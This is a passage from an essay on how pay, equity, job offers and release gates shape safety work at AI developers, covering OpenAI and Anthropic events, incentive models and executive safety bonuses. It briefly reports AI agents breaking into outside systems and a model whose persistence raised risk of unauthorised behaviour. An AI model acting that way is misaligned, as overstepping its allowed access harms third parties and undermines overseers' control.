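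The public evidence does not prove that OpenAI punished disagreement. All three researchers had recently expressed alarm in public, but people who work closely with outside groups are more likely both to voice concerns and to break a rule on sharing information, so either could explain the firings. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak wrote that he was "very happy" to be allowed to criticise the company publicly, which is some evidence that OpenAI tolerated dissent, at least for a time.

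The remaining staff will respond to what they believe happened. If a researcher thinks that working closely with an outside evaluator carries a 5% risk of dismissal, and dismissal would cost them $1 million, the expected cost is $50,000. Researchers who don't know where the limits are face this expected cost even if they would never break a rule. The letter therefore asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. thezvi, who sympathises with the researchers, calls the clarity of those rules an early test of the company's intentions.

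OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, including that it keep its commitment to bring in outside assessors. Agreeing is easy, but OpenAI also said it was finalising contracts with such assessors and would announce details within weeks. Korbak had feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR.

### Reputation and a release bonus

Whether reputation counteracts a release bonus depends on which work builds the reputation. In the earlier multitask model, let r1 be the reputational reward for a unit of release work and r2 the reward for a unit of safety work. Safety work becomes

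e2 = (s + r2 − γ(β + r1)) / (1 − γ²)

so reputation increases safety work only if r2 is greater than γ·r1. The table uses a release bonus rate of 1.5, tasks that compete (γ = 0.5) and a researcher with s = 1. The reputational reward is 0.5 for a newcomer and 0.1 for an established researcher, as in the two-period example with δ close to 1.

| Work that builds a reputation | Newcomer's safety work | Established researcher's safety work |
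|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Safety work | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Both equally | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Release work | 0 | 0.27 |

If people in the field admire careful testing and can see who did it, reputation more than offsets the bonus's effect on a newcomer. If they admire launches, the newcomer stops doing safety work. Established researchers change their behavior much less in either case, so they are a better choice for checks that nobody outside the developer will see.

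A release earns credit the same day, while a failure caused by skipped checks may take years to appear, so timing favours launching. In the two-year example of deferred pay, the company had to put $3.6 million at risk to offset a $200,000 bonus, 18 times as much. If reputation alone had to deter the same shortcut, the damage to a person's reputation from a failure traced to them would have to be 18 times the credit they got for the launch. Damage that large may be realistic for an executive whose name outsiders associate with the model, but less so for one of a hundred testers.

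A company can also adjust its launch bonus for the reputation staff already gain from launches. When release work and safety work were each worth 2 to the company, the best reward for a unit of release work was 1. If launches already bring newcomers a reputational reward of 0.5, the company should add a bonus of 0.5 for them, compared with 0.9 for established researchers. Paying everyone the same bonus would push newcomers too hard towards release.

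## How job offers, vesting and the power to leave change the picture

In the one-year model, the company had to match the researcher's outside option, u, only once, at hiring. In a job that lasts for years, it has to do so all the time. If V again stands for the value of everything still to come from the company, the researcher stays as long as

V ≥ u

This condition limits how much the company can threaten to take away. It can lower V by withholding shares or a promotion, but the researcher leaves once V falls below u. Suppose the rest of the job is worth $4 million and the best alternative is worth $1 million. The company can then put up to $3 million at risk, which is more than the $2.5 million needed in the earlier example to deter an employee from skipping safety checks for a $200,000 bonus. If a rival's offer raises the alternative to $3.5 million, the company can put only $500,000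 at risk, which deters skipping checks for a gain of up to $40,000. To put $2.5 million at risk again, it would have to make the job worth $6 million.

The calculation assumes that the rival would still hire the researcher after a failure. If the failure became public, the outside option would be worth less too, and the threat would become more effective.

### Outside options in a long relationship

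Sannikov (2008), in *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal-Agent Problem*, models how V changes over time. V grows with interest, like a debt the company owes the agent, and shrinks as the company pays the agent. As before, effort depends on how strongly V responds to results, but a stronger response also makes a run of bad luck more likely to push V low enough that the agent quits.

A better outside option raises the quitting point. Sannikov finds that the company then pays less now and more later, which moves V away from that point. It also relies more on immediate incentives, such as bonuses, and less on distant ones, such as promotion. At any given wage, the agent works less hard than one who cannot leave.

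Late pay is compatible with immediate incentives because pay can come late without rewarding effort, as with time-vested shares. AI developers use these shares heavily, which fits the prediction about late pay, although young companies also pay in shares to save cash. The shift towards immediate incentives is bad for long-term alignment research, whose results arrive too late to count towards this year's bonus.

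Promotion normally helps, because the company can reward good work with a better job instead of cash. It helps less when the new job teaches skills that other employers want. For instance, a researcher put in charge of a well-known evaluation team will get better offers from rivals.

Sannikov assumes that the agent cannot save, which is not true of researchers who have sold millions of dollars' worth of shares. He expects his main conclusions about pay and incentives to hold without this assumption, but he does not prove that they do.

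Outside offers can also motivate people. In Grochulski and Zhang's *Market-based incentives*, strong performance raises an agent's market value until the employer has to offer a raise to keep them, and the prospect of that raise encourages hard work. In the one-year example, the researcher would need no bonus if a success added $100,000 to what rivals would pay. Like other career concerns, this incentive does little to encourage confidential safety checks.

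### How competition strengthens bonuses

Competition between companies for able people may also distort the work those people do. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2015) adds this competition to the multitask model and assumes that employers cannot tell in advance which applicants are most able.

In the earlier example, release work competes with safety work, a unit of either is worth 2 to the company, and the best bonus rate for release work is 1. Suppose able researchers produce a third of a unit more release work than others for the same effort. That extra output is worth 0.67 to the company, but the bonus pays them only 0.33 for it. A rival could try to hire them away by adding the other 0.33 as salary, but less able researchers would then apply for the same contract and collect the salary without producing the extra output.

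Companies therefore raise the bonus rate until only able researchers want the contract. In this example, that happens at a rate of 1.5, and the able researchers' safety work falls from 0.67 to 0.33. Less able researchers keep the rate of 1. So competition reduces safety work most among the researchers a developer most wants to hire. The bonus rate rises further when the gap in ability is wider.

An employer with no rivals makes the opposite mistake and sets bonuses for less able staff too low, because this lets it pay able staff less. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that moderate competition for staff is better than none or a great deal. If the unmeasured task also protects outsiders, as safety work does, strong competition does harm beyond the companies' own losses.

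Capping the bonus rate at 1 would solve the problem in the simplest version of the model. But companies might then compete in other ways, such as the weaker clawbacks and easier terms for quitting that Bénabou and Tirole mention. A cap on launch bonuses at AI developers could therefore weaken the deferred pay meant to discourage carelessness.

The model may fit AI developers only partly. Companies can judge well-known researchers by their published work, so they have less need to use bonuses to identify talent. There is also no firm evidence that rival offers reward meeting release dates. The model's prediction is most plausible for junior staff, whose ability employers cannot yet judge.

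### Leaving before the risks appear

Job offers also let people move on before anyone learns how good their work was. In *Seeking Alpha* (Acharya, Pagano and Volpin, 2016), managers run projects whose hidden risks depend on their skill. At first, not even the managers know who is skilled. An employer finds out if the manager stays until the project ends, but learns less from the result if the manager leaves early.

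Suppose 40% of the researchers who design safeguards are good at it. A good designer is worth $900,000 a year to an employer and a weak one $300,000. Once a company identifies a weak designer, it moves them to routine testing, where they are worth $400,000. If pay equals expected value, the choice looks like this.

| Choice | Pay afterwards | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Stay until the results are known | 40% chance of $900,000, 60% chance of $400,000 | $600,000 |
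| Leave early, with ability still unknown | $540,000 for certain | $540,000 |

A researcher who dislikes risk may give up the extra $60,000 and leave. Weak designers then keep building safeguards at one company after another. In this model, the harm arises because employers learn too slowly who should be doing which job, not because anyone is lazy or dishonest.

Companies could discourage early exits by making pay depend on the project's final result or on staying. Acharya and colleagues find that a company in a competitive labour market has no incentive to do so. They also find that obstacles to changing jobs can help, though moving can also bring people to employers that suit them better.

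No published study has tested this on AI researchers. The model probably applies best to safeguards and monitoring systems, because it can take months to learn whether they work. With a standard evaluation that takes a week, a researcher has little time to leave before the result is known.

### Credit analysts who hoped for jobs at banks

Credit-rating agencies offer evidence on how the hope of a better job affects people who judge risk. Banks pay agencies such as Moody's to rate the securities they sell, and often hire the agencies' analysts. An analyst who hopes for a job at a bank might therefore rate its securities too favorably, or might work harder to impress it.

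*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) followed 245 Moody's analysts and 24,406 of their ratings from 2000 to 2009. About 27% of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank that sold securities rated by Moody's, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated themselves. Kempf measured each rating's accuracy by how much a separate team at Moody's later corrected it.

An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products was 78% more likely to be hired by a bank. To test whether the prospect of a bank job also made analysts more accurate, Kempf used changes in banks' demand for staff, and departures by analysts who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated other kinds of securities. When the chance of being hired rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38% to 44%.

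Analysts who were optimistic about a particular bank's deal were more likely to get a job at that bank, but general optimism did not help. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, found a similar pattern by comparing analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. Analysts about to change jobs inflated their ratings of their future employers, but not of the other companies they rated.

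These results apply most directly to outside evaluators, who test models for AI developers that might later hire them. Banning all such hires could remove a reason to do good work. Kempf suggests that barring analysts only from joining companies they had recently rated would reduce effort less than a full ban. For AI evaluators, a similar rule might require a waiting period before joining a developer whose models they had just tested.

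Banks could see the analysts' ratings and later corrections, whereas much of an AI tester's work is confidential. Kempf compared analysts within Moody's, so her results do not show whether the agency as a whole was too lenient before the financial crisis.

### When a rival repays lost shares

Deferred pay deters carelessness only if employees actually lose it. A rival that wants to hire someone may repay the shares they forfeit by leaving. If an employee stands to forfeit F and a rival repays a share ρ of it, the real loss is

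(1 − ρ) × F

The table applies this to the $2.5 million from the deferred-pay example.

| Share repaid by rival | Real loss | Largest gain from skipping checks that it deters | Forfeiture needed to deter a $200,000 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.5 million | $200,000 | $2.5 million |
| 50% | $1.25 million | $100,000 | $5 million |
| 80% | $500,000 | $40,000 | $12.5 million |
| 100% | None | None | No amount is enough |

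In *Buy-outs of variable remuneration* (2016), Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority addressed banks that "buy out" a recruit's cancelled bonuses by compensating the recruit for what the previous employer withdrew. Existing clawback rules did little to help because they covered only pay that had vested before the employee left.

The new rule let the old employer send the new one a notice to reduce the bought-out award, so the penalty stayed in place when the employee moved. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2016), the new employer had to make the reduction unless it had already cut the award itself.

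A similar rule for AI developers would make deferred pay much harder to escape. It would also require one developer to act on a competitor's claim that its former employee had been careless. A company could misuse that power against a critic, so an independent body would need to review these claims.

A rival's offer to repay what an employee forfeits protects careless employees, but it also makes it cheaper to leave on principle. A researcher who would forfeit $2.5 million by resigning loses only $500,000 if a rival repays 80%. People who stay can also refuse more easily. Suppose a tester thinks that refusing to approve a model carries a 20% risk of dismissal. If losing the job would cost $3 million, the expected cost of refusing is $600,000. If a good outside offer cuts the loss to $500,000, the expected cost falls to $100,000.

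The protection that outside job offers provide may be weaker for public critics. A rival will readily hire someone who can improve its models, but it may hesitate to hire someone who has just said that the whole industry is moving too fast.

### Rival offers, vesting cliffs and share sales

Offers to AI researchers became very large in 2025. In June, Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff at OpenAI signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few senior people had received offers of that kind and that the money was not simply a signing bonus. OpenAI's special retention award followed in August.

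OpenAI's decision to drop its six-month vesting cliff that December also changed what new staff lose by leaving. Suppose a new hire has a $6 million grant that vests evenly over four years, or $125,000 a month. With a six-month cliff, they would leave with nothing if they resigned after four months, but with $750,000 if they waited two more. Without the cliff, they would leave with $500,000 after four months, and waiting two more would add $250,000, so the reward for waiting is two-thirds smaller.

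New employees therefore have the strongest reason to keep quiet just before a vesting cliff. Without the cliff, a researcher who resigns early loses less equity, whether they leave because they have seen something alarming or because they want to take a better offer. Employees also keep some equity if the company dismisses them in their first months for raising an objection.

Even vested shares do not make their owner financially independent if the owner cannot sell them. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic had sold about $14 billion of shares privately over five years. More than $9 billion of this went to OpenAI's employees, in at least eight sales. Anthropic ran its first buyback in May 2025 and arranged another sale early in 2026.

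The $14 billion includes investors' sales, so staff received less than that. No published figures show how much went to safety researchers. For those who did sell, the money makes it less risky to argue with the company. A researcher with $3 million in the bank can afford to be out of work for years. But an approaching sale works like a vesting cliff, because someone who expects to sell $1 million of shares next month has a good reason to postpone a warning that might lower the share price or lead to dismissal.

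### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees can normally leave and speak freely without losing shares that have vested. But in May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI staff had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign or later broke the promise. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed.

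Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, had resigned days before the report. According to Fortune (2024), he said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". His criticism showed that some staff would speak out, but the report left outsiders unsure how many others had stayed silent to keep their shares.

Under the agreement, someone with $2 million of vested equity stood to lose all of it by criticizing the company publicly. The timing was especially bad for safety, because people who have just left know the most about current problems and no longer fear dismissal. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

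Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Later that month the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and released them from the promise not to criticise it unless the promise was mutual. The threat could have had an effect even though OpenAI never used it, because staff who kept silent gave the company no reason to use it.

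### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over the dangers of AI. He had worked there for four months, and his first shares would have vested after six. "I left before any of my equity vested," he told Axios' *Scoop*, adding that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. His resignation post, which said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, drew more than 115 million views.

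Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he was concerned about the future. Under pressure to race, he said, "you have to cut corners" or skip steps in oversight. His resignation is therefore evidence of how one insider judged the risks and incentives, not evidence that Anthropic had skipped any checks.

Giving up shares made his warning more believable, since he would have earned money by staying silent for two more months. The size of his grant is not public, so it is hard to say how much more believable. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which could lose value if the public turned against AI but could gain if his criticism hurt a competitor. Researchers who had earlier left other companies, especially Google, over safety had mostly worked there for years, and Axios presumes their shares had vested.

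Some people who stayed described their equity in similar terms. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic safety employee, as willing to "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Saying this doesn't require giving anything up, as resigning does. But if even some safety staff think this way, the calculations based on money alone overstate how much equity affects them.

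Days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk each agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Coxon's warning may have contributed, but new disclosures about AI agents breaking into outside systems came out the same week and would have put pressure on the companies anyway.

### Staff pressure on OpenAI's president

Employees have more leverage over a large company when many threaten to leave together, because one resignation rarely costs it much. Suppose each departure would cost a developer $3 million and giving in to a demand would cost it $100 million. A threat by 30 people would fail, while one by 40 would succeed. Each employee has to believe that enough others will join, which is easier if they all have another job to go to.

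OpenAI's staff were in that position in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. More than 730 of them signed a letter threatening to move to a new research team at Microsoft unless he returned, according to Catacora (2023), in *Employee Power Play Puts Altman, Brockman Back At The Helm Of OpenAI*. Even Ilya Sutskever, the board member who had led the push to remove Altman, signed it, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*. The board reinstated Altman within days. By threatening to leave, the staff overruled the board responsible for OpenAI's mission, so the power to leave does not necessarily favour caution.

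In 2026 OpenAI staff used their leverage to oppose the company's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that supports pro-AI candidates for the US Congress, and the group said the couple would give another $25 million. Some employees saw this as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. At a tense meeting in May, staff pressed the head of global affairs to clarify OpenAI's links with the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

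Drawing on internal messages, Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* that OpenAI said in a June 1 post that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days later, according to Lovely, Brockman told staff that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to donate more. Employees had warned that the donations could drive people to competitors such as Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's summary of Lovely's account, *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026).

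Staff pressure probably contributed to Brockman's decision to back out of the second donation, since he addressed employees' complaints directly, but it may not have been the only cause. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, notes that the money was due in the first quarter of 2026 and did not arrive, so Brockman may have had doubts before the meeting in May. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival political group to which OpenAI employees pledged more than $200,000, credited pressure from both inside and outside the company.

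The concession also cost OpenAI nothing, because Brockman had said he gave the money in a personal capacity, and backing out saved him $25 million. Delaying a major model could cost the company a lot of money and would lower the value of the employees' own shares, so it is unclear whether staff would unite as easily behind a demand for longer safety checks.

### Why fear of departures can make a pause costly

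Researchers who want to keep making models more capable also have the power to leave. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an online essay, argues that this could stop a developer from pausing when its models become dangerous. A pause would leave many of these researchers without their usual work. They have high status and long-standing connections within the company, so they could organise opposition, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. They could also take their knowledge to a competitor that had not paused.

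A company that expects to lose its best researchers if it pauses has a strong reason never to pause. If they do leave, the pause may also achieve little, because they will speed up work at a less cautious rival.

Paying researchers in shares makes the problem worse. Suppose a researcher has $5 million of unvested shares and a pause would lower their value by 30%, to $3.5 million. A rival can then hire the researcher away by offering $4 million. If half of the $5 million were in deferred cash instead, the package would be worth $4.25 million after the pause, and the researcher would earn more by staying. One reader of the essay therefore recommended paying staff mainly in money that keeps its value when work on capabilities stops. Another suggested that developers buy back employees' existing shares.

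The essay recommends warning staff early about a possible pause, planning new roles for them and offering paid time off to those who are unhappy. It also calls for companies to agree to pause together. Such an agreement would weaken researchers' threats to leave, because they would have fewer places to continue the same work. The four leaders who called for a slowdown in September 2026 made only voluntary commitments, so researchers could not be sure that every rival would slow down.

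One reply to the essay is that, during a pause, a developer should move its capability researchers to safety work instead of sending them home. They would keep their jobs, and the extra safety research could end the pause sooner. Large software companies often reorganise teams, and people who maintain servers or prepare data could continue much as before. Each researcher could agree in advance on a "pause role", a safety project to join if the company stops capability work.

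The essay's author doubted that a company could move many people within days, especially if its leaders were unsure whether a pause was necessary. The right projects would also depend on what had caused the pause. Supporters of the idea answered that safety should take a growing share of staff and resources as models become more dangerous, so that fewer people would have to move at once.

A developer can switch its AI agents from capability research to safety research in an afternoon, and the agents have no shares to lose and cannot take a job elsewhere. But the people who know how to direct them can still leave, and as agents do more of the work, each of those people could help a rival more than a single researcher could before.

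## Attempts to make pay and schedules favour safety

A pause is easier to carry out if a company has decided in advance what would trigger it, and release gates are an attempt to do this. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also postponed training and launches, and moved people to safety work. Companies in other industries have tried paying executives for safety, and some AI developers have agreed to outside checks.

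### How a gate gets safeguards built

A gate can give people who want to launch a reason to help with safety. Suppose a launch must wait for a misuse filter that takes 100 person-weeks to build. A safety team of ten would need ten weeks. If 40 engineers from the release team joined them and the work divided evenly, the filter would take two weeks and the launch would come eight weeks sooner. Without a gate, helping would only take those engineers away from the work that earns their bonus. A gate also avoids the last-minute rush that a bonus deadline produces.

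By December 2025, twelve AI developers had published policies for managing severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of these policies included conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight included conditions for halting its development.

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out capability levels, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic was to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the policy as an "internal forcing function", meant to make staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching and training models.

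The gate worked best for protections against chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stricter set of protections, including classifiers, AI filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's revision, believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the gate. Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that building the filters was only part of the job. Other teams had to fit them into the product, keep running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get partner companies to use the filters too. Many of these people were busy with other priorities, and they knew from the policy that the company's leadership wanted this work done.

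Karnofsky was judging a scheme he had helped to run, and nobody can observe how Anthropic would have acted without the policy. He was also unsure whether the result justified the effort. He thought the gate had drawn attention to a few prominent security measures, such as limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, and perhaps away from many small improvements. This is the multitask problem within safety work, because the gate rewards work on the safeguards it names more than work on others.

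### Why a strict gate can lower standards

A gate is only useful if the company admits when a model has reached it. Suppose the company sees a probability p that a new model has crossed a threshold. Declaring this costs C, the profit it loses while building the required safeguards. If the company says nothing and the truth comes out, it loses H in fines, customers and reputation. A company that counts only its own losses will declare the threshold crossed when

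p × H ≥ C

The table assumes that H is $10 billion and each month of delay costs $200 million.

| Time needed for safeguards | Cost of declaring | Probability at which the company declares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $200 million | 2% |
| 6 months | $1.2 billion | 12% |
| 2 years | $4.8 billion | 48% |

The most demanding safeguards may come with the least honest assessments. Uncertain tests worsen this problem, because a company that wrongly kept quiet can later say the evidence was unclear, which lowers H.

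Anthropic faced this problem as its models improved. Karnofsky thought the policy's next levels would require protection against theft by state-backed hackers. He saw no way to achieve that within about two years without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. The urgency of the earlier work was also gone. Staff could gamble on unlikely solutions or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. Researchers in Green and Taylor's model likewise give up when they have too little time left to succeed.

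In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. It kept its existing safeguards but turned the most demanding future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. The company said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a laboratory trial of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended. It also said that governments had acted slowly and that some of the higher requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also reports the company's argument that a developer that slowed down alone would fall behind less responsible rivals.

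The new policy relies on public goals instead. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety projects and grades its own progress. It also publishes a report on the risks from its models every three to six months. Karnofsky expects that missing a goal would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and affect performance reviews. He concedes that this is a weaker threat than having to stop training, but argues that people work harder towards a goal they can reach. If managers do use the goals in reviews, the roadmap's goals will become milestones for pay and promotion, with the usual risk that staff choose easy ones.

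Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They had already doubted that the company would pause, partly because an escape clause let it relax its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. Still, they think the revision makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they point out that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own results. One of their suggestions is that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap, which outsiders could check more easily than research progress.

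The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July 2026. Revisions can improve a policy, but staff who expect the requirements to change before a launch have less reason to hurry to meet them, just as researchers who expect an extension start more slowly.

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, at which its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards even during development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks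 first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The framework may well have needed revision, since its writers had to anticipate dangers they could not yet observe. But a company that rewrites a threshold while one of its models may be crossing it has an obvious motive to make the new one more lenient. OpenAI could remove that suspicion by applying the old rules to Astra and the new ones only to later models.

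### OpenAI's postponed launches

OpenAI's slowdown in August included a two-week pause in training. The company also began using more AI models to monitor others during training and testing, which it expected to add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had "incurred great cost". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in at Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra as the reasons for the new safeguards.

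*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety. Even a modest shift can matter to a safety team. Gan's model starts with 5% of computing power going to safety research, so moving another 5% to 10% of the total would double or triple the team's share. The extra computing power would help less if the team lacked people to design experiments and read the results, or if the company took it back for the next launch.

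OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, about five weeks after announcing that it would slow the release. Later that month it again paused training of its most advanced models and held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its researchers' concerns. The new version was more persistent in finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the new version "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

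This is one of the few documented cases in which researchers' concerns moved a launch date at a leading developer. It should encourage researchers who thought reporting problems was pointless. But when a warning is more likely to delay a launch, reporting honestly also costs more for anyone with a launch bonus. In the earlier example, if managers took warnings more seriously and the chance of a delay rose from 60% to 90%, the reward needed for an honest report would rise from $40,000 to $70,000. A company that listens to its testers therefore has even more reason to take them off launch bonuses.

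Sceptics noticed that OpenAI was also short of chips at the time. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because Astra was using so much computing power. A company in that position loses less by pausing training, since it may be able to use some of the idle chips to serve customers. This does not show that the shortage caused the pause.

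More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition in late July asking for a mechanism to slow development, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with other developers, though some of those developers might refuse.

### Anthropic's delay and the staff it moved

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full stop but argues that developers now need to "slow down enough" to handle the risks. According to WPXI, he said that no security incident had caused the delay and that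 Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed far enough by January.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running its models. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that it was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model, according to Deutscher's (2026) *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*.

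A hundred people, about 2% of Anthropic's staff, would provide 600 person-weeks in six weeks, or more than eleven years of one person's work. The company gives up less by moving people from pretraining while it is on hold, and the move gives them something to do during the wait, much like the "pause roles" that some people have proposed for a longer halt.

How hard pretraining engineers work after moving to safety may depend on how long they expect to stay. Managers know little about how good these engineers are at alignment, so those who plan to stay have a reason to prove their ability, as newcomers do. Those who expect to return to pretraining in January would do better to keep up with developments there.

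If Anthropic starts pretraining six weeks late but keeps the planned launch date, the lost time could even come out of the final safety checks, as with any delay before testing. Better safeguards and training methods might make up for this, but the surest protection would be to delay the launch by at least six weeks as well.

Tech Trenches' sceptical newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, because outsiders never saw the original date and won't see training begin. Anthropic had also already told investors in its October 26 prospectus that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and it listed the effect on its competitive position as a risk. Meanwhile, it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic postponed something, since a false statement in a prospectus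 carries legal risk.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, making Amodei's 2025 block of restricted stock units worth about $25 million more than the day before. If investors reliably rewarded caution, staff who hold equity would have a financial reason to support delays. One day's rise is weak evidence that investors do this. They could have read about the delay a month earlier, and index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close because the index provider MSCI was adding them to its global indexes.

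### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Security, alignment and safety researchers can use the model during that time, once the company has cleared it for internal use. This head start could bring safety work forward.

The wait is short compared with the time it takes to develop a model. Suppose a developer uses each model to help build the next and produces one every 90 days. Stopping all capability work for 14 days each cycle would lengthen the cycle to 104 days and slow progress by about 13%. The effect would be smaller if researchers kept working with older models, as they could. By comparison, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei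 wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which by the same calculation would slow progress by at most 40% to 50%.

The exemption also gives researchers a reason to describe their work as safety research. Safety research can be hard to distinguish from other research, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can count as both. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work qualifies and has not said that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of which projects used the model. The company could keep such a record automatically and let an outside evaluator inspect it.

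### Safety targets in executive pay

Microsoft went further than changing dates and moving staff by changing its bonuses. In May 2024, a month after a US government review blamed it for a preventable breach of officials' email, the company said that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June that, from July, cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual part of their annual bonus. That part is half of the bonus, so security determines about a sixth of the total. Microsoft also added security to every employee's performance review.

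The amounts are small for top executives. Chief executive Satya Nadella received about $96.5 million for fiscal 2025, including a cash bonus of about $9.5 million. A sixth of that bonus is about $1.6 million, less than 2% of his total pay. The year before, Nadella asked the board to cut his bonus because of the security failures. The board paid him a bonus of $5.2 million, about half of what he would otherwise have received, but his total pay still rose 63% because of his stock.

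Microsoft put more effort into security, and by September 2024 it reported having the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on it. Public criticism and the risk of losing government customers could have produced much of this effort without the bonus. In July 2025 hackers still broke into organisations around the world through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software that a first repair had failed to close. One attack does not show that the scheme failed, since nobody knows how many others the extra work prevented.

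A safety bonus can reward the wrong measure, as it did at the drilling company Transocean. In April 2010 an explosion on its rig Deepwater Horizon, which was drilling for BP, killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our company's history", based on its rates of recorded and potentially severe incidents, and paid executives about two-thirds of the available safety bonus. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

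A count of incidents can improve in the year of a disaster because it gives a death about the same weight as a sprained ankle. If a company cuts its injuries from 200 to 150 but then has an explosion that kills 11 people, it records 161 incidents, a fall of almost 20%. Transocean's second measure gave more weight to severity, but it did not prevent the bonus either. An AI developer that paid executives for reducing the number of successful attacks on its filters could similarly reward them even if one of the remaining attacks revealed how to make a pathogen. The developer could instead cancel the whole safety bonus after any severe failure. However, bonuses for low counts can discourage reporting, and a larger loss would give staff a stronger reason to hide a severe failure.

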